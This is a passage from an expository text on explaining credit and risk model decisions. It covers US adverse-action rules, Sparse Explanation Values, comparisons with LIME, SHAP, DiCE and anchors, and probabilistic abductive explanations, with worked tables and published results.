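The default group can also be too large. Suppose three rules apply to 180 of 1,000 applicants and the default refuses the other 820. The model is short, but for most people the only explanation is that no rule applied. The score used by CORELS doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't penalize the default. Antony and colleagues say that existing methods for rule sets often have poor coverage, and report that their own method increases coverage more than 2.5 times on average over the next best method.

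A bank can spot the problem by printing the number of cases and the error rate beside each rule, including the default. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal it. In the larger set of New York police records, officers found a weapon in about 3% of searches, so a list with no rules except a default of "no weapon" would be right about 97% of the time.

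## Explaining single decisions briefly when the model is large

When a bank turns down a loan application, the applicant wants the reasons for that one decision. She may never see the model, and most of its rules or weights may not have affected her case. So a bank that uses a large model may still be able to give her a short explanation.

In the United States, lenders must give applicants the specific, principal reasons for refusing them credit under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, an article by the trade association America's Credit Unions, a lender can't tell an applicant only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The rule doesn't set a number of reasons, but in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB writes that listing more than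 four is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant", though it cites no evidence for that figure.

The commentary is stricter about accuracy than about length. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant will find it odd (the bureau's example is the age of a car). But the letter may name a factor without explaining how it counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The applicant can't tell from this whether she has lived at her address for too short or too long a time, or what would have changed the result.

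The bureau amended Regulation B on 22 April 2026. The changes listed in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* concern discrimination without intent, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes, not the rules on refusal letters. They took effect on 21 July, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). In May the bureau also stopped requiring lenders to report their reasons for refusing small businesses, but that rule covers data collection, not letters to applicants.

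A lender whose model uses a hundred factors therefore has to pick out a few. The commentary allows several methods and describes two, both of which compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. Researchers have since used the same idea to measure how short an explanation can be.

### Switching features between an applicant and a reference

*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *Sparse Explanation Value* (SEV), which counts how many features have to change between a case and a reference case to flip the prediction. The reference is a typical case that gets the opposite prediction. In the paper's experiments, it has the average value of each numerical feature and the most common value of every other feature.

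Suppose the model has p features. A program can mix the applicant x with the reference r by taking some values from one and the rest from the other. Each mixture has a code b of p zeros and ones, where 1 means that the feature has the applicant's value and 0 means that it has the reference's value. There are 2^p mixtures, from all zeros (the reference) to all ones (the applicant). If the model refuses the applicant and approves the reference, then:

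- SEV-plus is the smallest number of ones in any mixture that the model refuses.
- SEV-minus is the smallest number of zeros in any mixture that the model approves.

SEV-plus is the smallest number of feature values we would have to copy from the applicant to a typical approved person for the model to deny that person. SEV-minus is the smallest number we would have to copy from the typical approved person to the applicant for the model to approve the applicant.

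Sun and colleagues illustrate this with an applicant who rents, wants more than $10,000 and left education after high school. The reference has a mortgage, a smaller loan and a bachelor's degree. Three features give eight mixtures:

| Code | Housing | Loan | Education | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 (reference) | Mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | Bachelor's | Low |
| 100 | Rent | $5,000–10,000 | Bachelor's | Low |
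| 010 | Mortgage | Over $10,000 | Bachelor's | High |
| 001 | Mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | High school | Low |
| 110 | Rent | Over $10,000 | Bachelor's | High |
| 101 | Rent | $5,000–10,000 | High school | High |
| 011 | Mortgage | Over $10,000 | High school | High |
| 111 (applicant) | Rent | Over $10,000 | High school | High |

The search for SEV-plus starts at 000 and changes one feature at a time. Neither renting nor a high-school education makes a difference, but the larger loan raises the risk to high, so SEV-plus is 1. The search for SEV-minus starts at 111. Switching any one feature to its reference value leaves the risk high, but switching both housing and the loan (001), or both the loan and education (100), lowers it, so SEV-minus is 2.

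The numbers differ because the applicant's large loan is enough for a high-risk prediction by itself, and so is the combination of renting and a high-school education. A letter that mentioned only the loan would give a true reason, but the model would still rate her high risk if she applied again for $8,000.

The gap between SEV-plus and SEV-minus can be much wider. If the bank refuses anyone who shows at least one of twelve warning signs, an applicant with three of them has an SEV-plus of 1, because adding any one of her signs to a reference applicant with none would lead to a refusal. Her SEV-minus is 3, because all three must be removed before the bank would accept her. If the bank instead refused only people who showed all three signs, her SEV-plus would be 3 and her SEV-minus 1.

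SEV-plus is similar to the size of a minimal sufficient explanation, but its condition is weaker because the other features stay at the reference's values instead of varying.

A program finds SEV-minus by trying each switch alone, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on, stopping at the first success. With 23 features, there are 253 pairs but almost 101,000 sets of six, so the search is quick only when a short explanation exists.

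### How short the explanations turn out to be

Sun and colleagues trained four ordinary kinds of model: two linear models, a small neural network, and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of 200 small decision trees. One linear model used an L1 penalty, which drives many weights to exactly zero, and the other used an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights but rarely to zero. None was trained to keep explanations short. The table gives the range of the four models' averages.

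| Data and positive prediction | Features | Mean SEV-plus | Mean SEV-minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (default) | 20 | 1.00–1.10 | 1.29–1.74 |
| FICO (serious late payment) | 23 | 1.00–1.28 | 2.46–3.58 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 7 | 1.01–1.12 | 1.13–1.53 |
| Adult (income over $50,000) | 14 | 1.96–2.97 | 1.13–1.21 |
| MIMIC-III (death in hospital) | 14 | 4.27–5.26 | 1.14–1.21 |

On German Credit, the 1.29 figure is for the L1 model. The three models that could use all 20 features average between 1.58 and 1.74, which is still short by any standard discussed so far. On the FICO data, from a company that produces credit scores, Sun and colleagues put the average at about 4, but that fits only the boosted trees, which average 3.58. The other models average between 2.46 and 2.83. For a sixth dataset, on diabetes, only the linear models' figures are usable, because the appendix repeats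 the FICO figures for the other two models.

The average patient in MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records, survives and is presumably far from the threshold for a prediction of death. It takes four or five bad readings to change the prediction for that patient to death, but for a patient predicted to die, replacing one reading is usually enough to change the prediction to survival. The pattern is reversed for borrowers in the FICO data, where one bad feature is enough to give the reference borrower an unfavorable prediction, but several features have to change before an applicant with an unfavorable prediction gets a favorable one.

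These are averages, and some applicants have no short explanation. In one of the FICO examples, lenders had checked the applicant's credit record ten times in six months, and she was using 95% of her revolving credit. Giving the reference either of these values would flip its prediction, so her SEV-plus is 1. But her SEV-minus explanation has five parts, one more than the bureau considers helpful. Two of them count the same credit checks, with and without the last seven days, so a bank could merge them and give four reasons with almost no loss of information.

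On the Adult data, Sun and colleagues compared model size with explanation size. The L1 model had 88% of its weights at zero and a mean SEV-plus of 1.95. A linear model trained for low SEV-plus had no zero weights and reached 1.00 (another table gives 1.10 for the same method). A large model can therefore have very short explanations.

A short model may still help, because only one of the two models in that comparison was trained for low SEV-plus. When neither model was trained for it, the L1 model had shorter explanations than the L2 model. Its mean SEV-plus was 1.95 against 2.30 on Adult, and its mean SEV-minus was 1.29 against 1.74 on German Credit and 2.46 against 2.76 on FICO. Sun and colleagues didn't ask anyone to use the explanations, so these figures measure how long the explanations are, not how well people understand them.

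### The reference helps to choose the reasons

Sun and colleagues call their explanations "completely faithful", and in one sense they are. The claim "with a smaller loan and a mortgage, this applicant would have been low risk" is true of the model, because the program ran the model itself on exactly that case, not a second model that approximates it. But a different comparison can give different reasons that are just as true.

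The two methods in the US commentary show this. CFPB lets a lender compare the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose a lender adds up points on four factors and approves anyone with at least 600. An applicant scores 560:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 150 | 180 | 170 |
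| Debts | 130 | 145 | 175 |
| Years at address | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| Income | 200 | 195 | 205 |
| Total | 560 | 610 | 635 |

She needs 40 more points to reach 600. Compared with people who just passed, she is furthest behind on her payment record (30 points) and then on debts (15). She would have to close both gaps to pass, so her SEV-minus is 2. Compared with all applicants, she is 45 points behind on debts, and closing that gap alone would be enough, so her SEV-minus is 1. Changing only the comparison group changes the main reason from her payment record to her debts. The commentary accepts both methods.

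In a model that adds up points, each switch is worth the same number of points whatever else has changed, so taking the largest shortfalls first reaches the pass mark in the fewest switches. The lender can list reasons in the order the commentary suggests, and SEV-minus is how many of those reasons must be switched to reverse the decision. This doesn't work for boosted trees or neural networks, where the effect of one switch depends on the others.

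Mixtures can also describe people who couldn't exist. Sun and colleagues give the example of a married 29-year-old man in the Adult data, for whom the model predicts an income above $50,000. In one of his SEV-minus explanations, changing his marital status to "never married" changes the prediction, but his household relationship, a separate feature, is still "husband". The training data presumably included few or no never-married husbands, so the model's prediction for one means little.

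Sun and colleagues acknowledge that causal links between features can rule out some of the switches. They suggest changing linked features together, which requires someone to know the links. That is easy for marital status and household role, but it is harder to say what else would differ about a person with ten more years of credit history.

### Comparison with LIME, SHAP and DiCE

Three older methods also explain single predictions of large models. LIME fits a simple weighted formula to the model's predictions for slightly altered copies of a case. SHAP divides a prediction among the features according to the average effect of adding each one to the others. DiCE, a *counterfactual* method, looks for altered versions of the case that get the opposite prediction.

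LIME and SHAP give each feature a weight instead of choosing a few. To compare them with SEV-minus, Sun and colleagues switched features to their reference values one at a time, in order of weight, until the prediction flipped. With boosted trees on the COMPAS data, they had to switch about half of the model's seven features on average. DiCE changed fewer features, and SEV-minus changed the fewest.

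SEV-minus is by definition the smallest number of switches to the reference, so switching features in the order given by LIME or SHAP could not have needed fewer. The size of the gap still shows that the features with the largest weights are often not the ones that would reverse a decision. The comparison with DiCE is a stronger test, because DiCE may change features to any value and could in principle have needed fewer changes.

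Sun and colleagues also find DiCE's explanations less sensible. For a man of 23 whom the model expected to reoffend, DiCE's explanation was that the prediction would have been "no" if he had committed five juvenile crimes instead of one. Under SEV-minus, the prediction would have been "no" if he had one prior offence instead of two. For a man of 19, DiCE raised his juvenile crimes from three to seven and his juvenile misdemeanours from two to eleven. SEV-minus either lowered his prior offences from three to one or removed his two misdemeanours.

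DiCE's explanation should not be sent to the 23-year-old man, but it is true of the model, which predicts "no" for a version of him with more juvenile crimes. An auditor would want to know about this serious defect. SEV-minus will seldom reveal such a defect because it moves only towards the typical low-risk person. Its explanation is more sensible and better for the person concerned, but it can make a model look more reasonable than it is.

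SEV-minus can also produce odd combinations here. The 19-year-old man has one juvenile felony, two misdemeanours and three juvenile crimes, so the last figure looks like a total. Removing the misdemeanours while leaving the total at three gives an inconsistent record.

Sun and colleagues support moving towards a typical case by citing experiments by Delaney and others, in which people who made up their own counterfactuals produced clear examples of the other class rather than borderline cases. But those experiments used images. A loan applicant may prefer a borderline case, because she probably cares more about the least she has to do to get the loan than about what a typical customer looks like.

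### Training a model for short explanations

If a model's explanations are too long, the modeller can retrain it with a penalty for long explanations. The SEV score can't serve as the penalty because it changes in whole steps, which gives the training method no direction for improvement. Sun and colleagues instead use a smoother measure of how close each training case comes to having an explanation of length 1.

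For SEV-minus, the procedure is:

1. Take a training case that the model predicts as positive, such as an applicant whose predicted risk is 0.80 when the threshold for refusal is 0.50.
2. Switch each feature to the reference value by itself and record the new risks, for instance 0.75, 0.70 and 0.58.
3. Keep the lowest, 0.58. It is still above 0.50, so no single switch rescues the applicant, and the case adds 0.58 to the penalty.
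4. Once some switch brings the risk down to 0.50 or less, count the case as 0.50, so that training gains nothing by pushing it further.

For SEV-plus, the procedure starts from the reference, switches one feature at a time to the applicant's value, and rewards the highest risk. The full quantity that training minimises is

prediction loss + C₁ × SEV penalty + C₂ × reference penalty

The modeller chooses C₁ and C₂. The reference penalty keeps the model from predicting the reference as positive, since SEV would then be meaningless. Training neural networks with the extra penalties took two to three times as long, but still only about ten minutes for the slowest dataset.

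Sun and colleagues say that the method shortens explanations without sacrificing accuracy. Their own tables support this for some datasets and not for others:

| Data and model | SEV-minus before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear (L2) | 1.18 → 1.03 | 0.85 → 0.84 |
| German Credit, linear (L2) | 1.75 → 1.04 | 0.73 → 0.75 |
| FICO, linear (L2) | 2.76 → 1.14 | 0.71 → 0.68 |
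| FICO, neural network | 2.83 → 1.52 | 0.72 → 0.67 |
| FICO, boosted trees | 3.58 → 1.84 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| Diabetes, linear (L2) | 1.53 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 0.56 |

The FICO explanations most needed shortening, and the models for that dataset make three to five more errors per 100 cases. On the diabetes data, the penalty lowered accuracy by six points and removed an average of half a feature from explanations that were already short.

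### What the volume penalty does to the boundary

For linear models, Sun and colleagues offer another penalty for SEV-plus, based on a theorem. Let β₁ to βₚ be the model's weights and let s be the reference's score, which is negative because the model approves the reference. The theorem gives the volume of the region of cases whose SEV-plus is k, for any k from 2 upwards:

V_k = c_k × |s/β₁| × |s/β₂| × … × |s/βₚ|

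The constant c_k doesn't depend on the weights. Each factor |s/βⱼ| is the distance from the reference to the decision boundary if only feature j changes, so the product is the volume of a box with those distances as its sides. If the box is small, few cases need two or more features to explain them, provided that cases are spread evenly. (In the proof, the region lies inside the box. With three or more features, some of it lies outside, because a case can be better than the reference on one feature. The formula survives with a different constant.)

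Since the sides of the box run from the reference to the boundary, the box can shrink only if the boundary comes closer to the reference along at least one feature. Take a bank that refuses anyone for whom

2 × missed payments + debts in tens of thousands of dollars − 6

is above zero, with a reference who has no missed payments and no debts. Three missed payments or debts of $60,000 would take the reference to the boundary, so the box has a volume of 3 × 6 = 18. An applicant with two missed payments and debts of $30,000 scores 4 + 3 − 6 = 1. Neither problem would be enough by itself, so her SEV-plus is 2.

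Replacing the 6 with a 3 shrinks the sides of the box to 1.5 and 3, and its volume to 4.5. Her two missed payments alone now score 4 − 3 = 1, so her SEV-plus falls to 1. Her explanation is half as long, but only because the bank has become stricter. It now refuses someone with one missed payment and debts of $20,000, whom it used to approve.

Raising the weights instead would have the same effect. A model with a constant of −6 and weights of 4 and 2 makes exactly the same decisions, and has the same box, as one with a constant of −3 and weights of 2 and 1. So the volume penalty shortens explanations by putting the typical approved person closer to refusal, and doesn't otherwise make the model's reasoning simpler.

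Two other parts of the training limit this. The prediction loss rises if the model starts refusing people who would have repaid, and the reference penalty applies if the reference comes too close to the threshold. But with Sun and colleagues' example margin, that penalty starts only when the reference's predicted risk exceeds 0.45, against a threshold of 0.50, so a typical approved person can end up just short of refusal without triggering it. Sun and colleagues report that optimised models on the Adult data made about as many positive predictions as before, which is evidence that they didn't become stricter overall on that data. The boundary could still pass close to the reference, and an auditor can check this by asking for the reference's predicted risk before and after training.

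An SEV-plus of 1 means little when the reference is that close, because almost any change can flip its prediction. In one of the German Credit examples, an applicant wanted to borrow 585 marks. The reference loan amount was 2,985 marks, and changing it to 585 was enough to make the reference high risk. As a reason for a refusal, "you asked for too small a loan" is short and true of the model, but it would baffle the applicant, who was also 20 years old and renting.

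### Leaving out age and sex

A bank may not want to tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been older. Sun and colleagues therefore defined a restricted SEV-minus, in which some features always keep the applicant's values. They tested it with a linear model on the COMPAS data, leaving out age and sex.

For 34% of the model's positive predictions, the restricted version found no explanation, because the model still predicted reoffending even with every permitted feature set to its reference value. After training with a penalty for restricted SEV, that share fell to 3%, and the number of prior offences became the most important factor in almost all explanations. Accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.65.

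The mean restricted SEV fell from 3.20 to 1.28, mainly because training produced explanations for cases that had none. Sun and colleagues count an unexplained case as if it needed all seven features in the model. Without those cases, the mean is about 1.2 before training and 1.1 after, so the existing explanations were already short.

The missing explanations were informative, though, because if no change to a person's record would alter the prediction, then age or sex is deciding it, and people ought to know that. Training for restricted SEV makes sure that changing some permitted feature can also flip the prediction, but it doesn't remove age or sex from the model. Suppose a model predicts reoffending for a man of 19 with one prior offence but not for a man of 40 with the same record. The younger man's restricted explanation is his prior offence, since without it the prediction would have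 been "no". He wouldn't learn from this that the same offence didn't lead to a prediction of reoffending for the older man.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that restricting explanations can hide bias. In US lending, it can also break the rule that refusal letters may not leave out a principal reason. The CFPB notes that the law allows some scoring systems to use age. A lender whose system uses age can give applicants restricted explanations to advise them on what to change, but its refusal letter must mention age if it was a principal reason.

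### Using several references

A single average reference is a poor comparison for some applicants. SEV counts how many features change, but not by how much. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) gives the example of a 21-year-old who is told that she would have got the loan with 15 years of credit history instead of three. The explanation contains only one feature, but she would have had to start borrowing at six.

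One remedy is to sort the approved cases into groups of similar people and use the centre of each group as a reference. The program compares each applicant with the nearest centre, so it might compare a young applicant with young people who got loans. Because the list of references is short, an expert can check each one before the bank uses it.

A nearby reference tends to make explanations longer, since each switch moves the applicant less. But on three of the datasets (COMPAS, German Credit and diabetes), the explanations sometimes became both shorter and closer to the applicant. The changed cases also tended to look more like real members of the approved group. If a changed case still looks unrealistic, the program can keep switching features to the reference's values until the case describes a plausible person, which makes the explanation longer. Sun, Wang and Rudin admit that it is hard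 to decide how plausible the result must be.

They also try moving the reference slightly, by up to 5, 10 or 20%, to wherever the model rates it as safer. This often lowers SEV-minus, because each switch to a safer reference has more effect. The volume penalty for SEV-plus does the opposite and brings the reference and the boundary closer together. Anyone who reports a low average SEV should therefore also state which version it is and how far the reference is from the threshold.

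Decision trees allow a neater solution, which uses every leaf with the opposite prediction as a reference. If one different answer on an applicant's path would have led directly to such a leaf, the explanation has one part. In the loan tree, the applicant with a clean payment record, an income of $35,000 and debts of $20,000 needs only a different answer to the question about debts. If she had also missed a payment, she would need two different answers, because a clean record would only send her on to the questions about income and debts, which she would fail.

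For small trees, Sun, Wang and Rudin search the whole Rashomon set (the trees nearly as accurate as the best) for the tree with the lowest average SEV. They report an average SEV of 1.00 with no loss of performance. This method avoids the trade-off in the FICO table above, but only for data that a small tree can predict well.

### Rule summaries of past decisions

SEV explanations don't tell an applicant how the model treats other people. A lender may truthfully give her debts as the reason for refusing her a loan, even though it approves someone else with the same debts. Chen, Lin and colleagues developed short rules for the same FICO data that at least hold for every past case (*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, 2018).

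One rule covers the 700 people with an external risk estimate below 63 and a revolving debt burden above 73, and the model predicts a high risk of default for all of them. An applicant who meets both conditions can see that the model has so far made the same prediction for everyone else who met them.

To find the shortest rule for an applicant, the program lists all the conditions that are true of her, such as "risk estimate below 63". The rule must exclude every past case with the opposite prediction, so each of those cases must fail at least one of the rule's conditions. The program chooses the smallest set of conditions that achieves this, a standard problem known as *minimum set cover*. For about 10,000 past cases, the program took less than seven seconds per rule, and the rules had fewer than three conditions on average.

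The shortest rule may describe very few people. In 9.7% of cases, it covered fewer than ten. Chen and colleagues therefore had the program look for the rule that covers the most past cases, first at the shortest possible length and then with one or two extra conditions allowed:

| Extra conditions allowed | Average number of conditions | Rules covering fewer than 10 past cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 4.7% |
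| One | 3.6 | 1.2% |
| Two | 4.4 | 0.2% |

Longer rules can cover more people, even though every condition excludes someone, because an extra condition lets the program loosen the others. For example, "debts above 90% of income" might exclude all the approved cases by itself, but "debts above 50% of income and a missed payment" might also exclude them while describing many more people.

Chen and colleagues call the rules summaries rather than explanations, because they describe patterns in the model's predictions, not how it calculates them. The model might refuse the 700 people for other reasons they happen to share. Unlike a minimal sufficient explanation, the rules are also not guaranteed to hold for new applicants. *Anchors*, a related type of rule, only have to hold with high probability.

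The number of past cases gives some idea of the risk of an exception. If ten people fit a rule and the model refused them all, the true exception rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. With 700 people, the limit is about 0.4%. Both figures are too optimistic, because the program picked the rule for having no exceptions in those records. A bank can get a fairer estimate by applying the rules to a later year's applicants and counting how many fit a rule but get the opposite prediction.

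## Shortening an explanation further and measuring what is lost

By definition, removing a feature from a minimal sufficient explanation makes it false for at least one input. For example, a bank's explanation for denying a loan might have nine conditions when its readers can follow only six. The bank can look for a shorter sufficient explanation of the same decision, but there may not be one. If it drops three conditions anyway, another applicant could meet the remaining six and still get the loan.

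How much this matters depends on how many such people there are. If one applicant in ten thousand is an exception, the shorter explanation is probably better than the complete one, because people will read it. If a third are exceptions, the shorter explanation is a poor guide to what the model does. The bank has to count the exceptions to know which situation it is in.

### Allowing a stated share of exceptions

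A probabilistic explanation is a set of feature values that keeps the prediction the same with at least a stated probability, written δ (delta). If v is the case and f is the model, a set S of features qualifies when

P(f(x) = f(v), given that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S) ≥ δ

In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) calculate this probability by counting what share of all possible inputs that match the case on the features in S get the same prediction. This share is the *precision* of S. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) notes that a sufficient explanation is one with a precision of 1. He also extends the definition to models that predict a number, such as a house price, by treating a prediction as unchanged if it stays within a chosen tolerance.

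We can calculate the precision by hand for the six-rule list discussed earlier. It has six yes/no features, so there are 64 possible inputs. In the case (0,1,0,1,0,1), the list predicts 0, and the shortest sufficient explanation consists of features 3, 4 and 6. The table gives the best set of each size, with all inputs equally likely:

| Number of features | Best set | Matching inputs | Of these, predicted 0 | Precision |
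|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 64 | 14 | 22% |
| 1 | {6} | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| 2 | {3, 6} | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| 3 | {3, 4, 6} | 8 | 8 | 100% |

A bank that accepts a precision of 75% can therefore leave out feature 4. The rule that decided this case also has a precision of 75%, but it has three conditions, on features 2, 4 and 6. The two-feature explanation is as faithful as the printed rule and one condition shorter.

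The top row is the baseline. The list predicts 0 for 22% of all inputs, so someone who knew nothing about the case would give that prediction a 22% chance. If a model refused 90% of all applicants, an explanation of a refusal with 90% precision would be no better than this kind of baseline.

### Why a true fact can weaken an explanation

Feature 6 alone has a precision of 44%, but adding feature 1 lowers it to 37.5%. Feature 1 is 0 in this case, which makes a prediction of 0 less likely because rules 3 and 5, which both predict 1, can apply only when feature 1 is 0. Adding feature 1 to features 3 and 6 lowers precision more, from 75% to 50%.

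A program that looks for short, precise explanations will therefore tend to leave out facts that count against the decision. If an applicant was refused despite a high income, the explanation probably won't include her income. That may be acceptable if she only wants to know what led to the refusal, but she won't learn that her case was close.

This also undermines the method of deleting features one at a time, which relies on a smaller set never doing better than a larger one. With probabilistic explanations, a smaller set can do better. For example, at a threshold of 40%, features 1 and 6 together fail but feature 6 alone passes.

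Suppose the program must explain the same case with a precision of at least 75%. If it tries to remove the features in order from 1 to 6, it ends with {3,6}. If it goes from 6 down to 1, it ends with {1,4,6}, which also has a precision of 75%. This second explanation is longer than necessary, and another set of three features, {3,4,6}, would have guaranteed the prediction.

Deleting features one at a time can keep features that could have been removed together. For example, a fraud model might look at the country of the card and the country of the shop, each of which can be any of ten countries, and raise an alert if exactly one of them is Malta. It raises no alert for a Maltese card in a Maltese shop. Knowing only one of the two countries gives a precision of 10%, because nine of the ten possible values for the other would trigger an alert. At a threshold of 80%, the program therefore keeps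 both features. But if it dropped both, the precision would be 82%, because most combinations of countries don't involve Malta.

Izza and colleagues call the result of one-by-one deletion *locally minimal*. No single feature can go, but removing several at once might still work.

### What the search costs

A solver needs to find only one exception to show that an explanation isn't sufficient. Calculating the precision means counting every exception, and finding the shortest explanation may mean repeating that count for a huge number of feature sets. For models written as Boolean circuits (networks of "and", "or" and "not"), finding the shortest explanation is complete for NP^PP, a class whose problems combine a search with a counting problem at each step. Computer scientists believe these problems are harder than the NP-hard problems that solvers often handle well. Izza and colleagues conclude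 that nobody is likely to find exact answers in practice for models in general.

Counting is easy for decision trees because each path covers a separate block of inputs. A program can multiply the number of values that each feature may still take on a path, then add up the results across paths. In one example, a tree has three features with four, four and two possible values. For one case, features 1 and 3 are a minimal sufficient explanation. Dropping feature 1 leaves 16 matching inputs, of which 15 get the same prediction, so feature 3 alone has a precision of 93.75%.

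They trained large trees on seven public datasets and computed the shortest explanations for up to 500 cases from each. These are four of the results, with the average precision in brackets:

| Data | Nodes in the tree | Average path | Sufficient explanation | At least 95% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email | 141 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 (96.1%) | 2.4 (92.4%) |
| Chess endgames | 231 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 (98.1%) | 3.2 (95.4%) |
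| Adult (income) | 1,241 | 10.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 (98.4%) | 5.6 (94.6%) |
| Letters of the alphabet | 3,261 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 (99.6%) | 7.7 (97.7%) |

Accepting a few exceptions halves the length of the explanation for spam email but hardly shortens it for letters of the alphabet, probably because that tree has 26 possible predictions. The faithfulness lost by shortening an explanation therefore depends on the model, and a bank can't rely on a figure from someone else's data.

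The theoretical weakness of deletion seldom mattered in these trees. On every dataset, at least 96% of the explanations it found could not be shortened even by removing several features at once. On average, its explanations were at most 0.2 features longer than the shortest ones, and it took a hundredth of a second or less, while the search for the shortest took up to 18 seconds.

Izza and colleagues also tested naive Bayes classifiers, which combine separate evidence from each feature as if the features were unrelated. On the Adult data, sufficient explanations for 200 people averaged 6.8 features, and the program tried to cut them to four:

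| Required precision | Average length | Average precision | People with four features or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4.8 | 98.7% | 48% |
| 95% | 3.9 | 96.9% | 80% |
| 93% | 3.4 | 95.2% | 90% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 93.5% | 94% |

The last column is the most useful for someone with a length limit. At 95%, the average explanation is within the limit, but one person in five still gets one that is too long. A naive Bayes model for chess endgames gave a more extreme result. With a target of seven features and a required precision of only 90%, explanations averaged 4.9 features, but the program missed the target in 36% of cases. The program used deletion, so shorter explanations might exist for some of those cases.

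For some models, explanations can barely be shortened. On a lending dataset with nine features, Izza and colleagues used a diagram similar to a decision tree, except that its branches can rejoin. Sufficient explanations averaged 8.0 features, and lowering the requirement to 90% reduced the average only to 7.2.

All these figures apply when every possible input is equally likely, and precision can change a great deal when some inputs are more common than others. In the six-rule list, features 3 and 6 have a precision of 75% because feature 1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If feature 1 were 1 in 90% of cases, and the other features stayed as they were, the same explanation would have a precision of 95%. If feature 1 were 1 in only 10% of cases, the precision would be 55%. A precision figure is therefore of very little use without a description of the inputs used to calculate it.

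### Anchors, whose exceptions nobody has counted

Exact counting requires access to the model and a form of model that makes counting easy. Many explanation tools need neither. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, are rules that should hold with high probability, and a program finds them just by running the model many times. In outline, it works like this:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to everyone.
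2. Take each condition that is true of the applicant and add it to the rule provisionally. Create altered copies of the applicant that still fit the rule, by drawing new values for the other features.
3. Run the model on the copies and record how often the prediction stays the same. Use more copies where it is hard to tell which condition is better.
4. Keep the most promising rules and add further conditions until the estimated precision reaches a threshold, by default 95%.

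The program doesn't examine the model's rules or weights, so it can miss exceptions that its copies don't include. It also measures precision only on the kinds of copies it creates. If it draws new values from training records with few large debts, its measurement will show little about how the model treats people with large debts.

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva checked anchors for boosted trees. They translated each path through a tree into a logical statement that if an input meets the path's conditions, the tree contributes a certain score. Further statements add up the scores for each class and select the highest. A solver then searches for an input that fits the anchor but gets a different prediction. If it finds one, the anchor isn't sufficient, and the program can repair it by adding conditions. If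 there is none, the program checks whether any of the anchor's conditions are unnecessary.

One example is a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. It classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor for this prediction had four conditions: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. But the same dataset includes a toad that meets all four, which the model classified as an amphibian. One sufficient explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The toad has four legs and no tail, so it doesn't meet the last two.

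Marques-Silva summarises the results for five datasets. "Redundant" means that an anchor was sufficient but had unnecessary conditions.

| Data | Not sufficient | Redundant | Sufficient and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Lending | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| German Credit | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

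An anchor counts as "not sufficient" in the first column if the solver finds a single exception, even one among millions of inputs, so the column is not an error rate. Anchors are only supposed to hold about 95% of the time, so most of them should fail this test. The results refute a stronger claim in the original description of anchors, quoted by Marques-Silva, that changes to the remaining features "do not matter". They don't show whether the weaker claim, that anchors have high precision, is true.

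Izza and colleagues' experiments on decision trees provide better evidence on that point, because they measured the precision of anchors exactly. They set the threshold at 95% and gave the program samples in which all inputs were equally likely, to match how they measured precision. Average precision ranged from 32% to 97% across the seven datasets and reached 95% on only one. The anchors were also often long. On Adult, they averaged 10.0 features with a precision of 93.7%, while the shortest probabilistic explanations averaged 6.2 features with a precision of 98.4%. On a dataset of textures, anchors averaged 17.5 features, while the paths in the tree averaged only 6.6 questions. Most of the features in those anchors weren't on the path.

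When the program drew its samples from the training data instead, the average precision was between 32% and 77%. That comparison is unfair to anchors, because the program selected them for their precision on one set of inputs and the researchers measured it on another. All these experiments used trees, for which exact methods are available. Someone who can only send inputs to a vendor's model can't use those methods, so an anchor may still be better than no explanation, although the advertised 95% precision is an estimate that needs checking.

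### Inputs that cannot occur

The toad was a real animal in the data, but the solver also counts impossible cases, such as a husband who has never married, as exceptions. A bank could reasonably object that it has no such applicants.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, exclude such inputs by learning from the data which combinations occur. They set the outcome aside and learn rules that predict each feature from the others, such as "if the relationship is husband, the marital status is married". They keep only rules with no exceptions in the training data, and they limit the search because long or rarely applicable rules never helped shorten explanations in practice. The solver then ignores every input that breaks one of these rules.

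Background knowledge can make explanations shorter. In one example, a rule list predicts that a married man with a high-school education who works in sales earns at least $50,000. Without background knowledge, a sufficient explanation needs his education, marital status, occupation and relationship ("husband"). Since every husband in the data is married, his marital status is unnecessary, and the other three features are enough. The program also reports which background rules an explanation relied on, so that a person can check whether those rules make sense.

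Yu and colleagues report that the measured correctness of anchors, LIME and SHAP in the audit may improve significantly once the solver leaves out combinations of feature values that don't occur. Marques-Silva still thinks explanations of this kind are unlikely to make AI more trustworthy.

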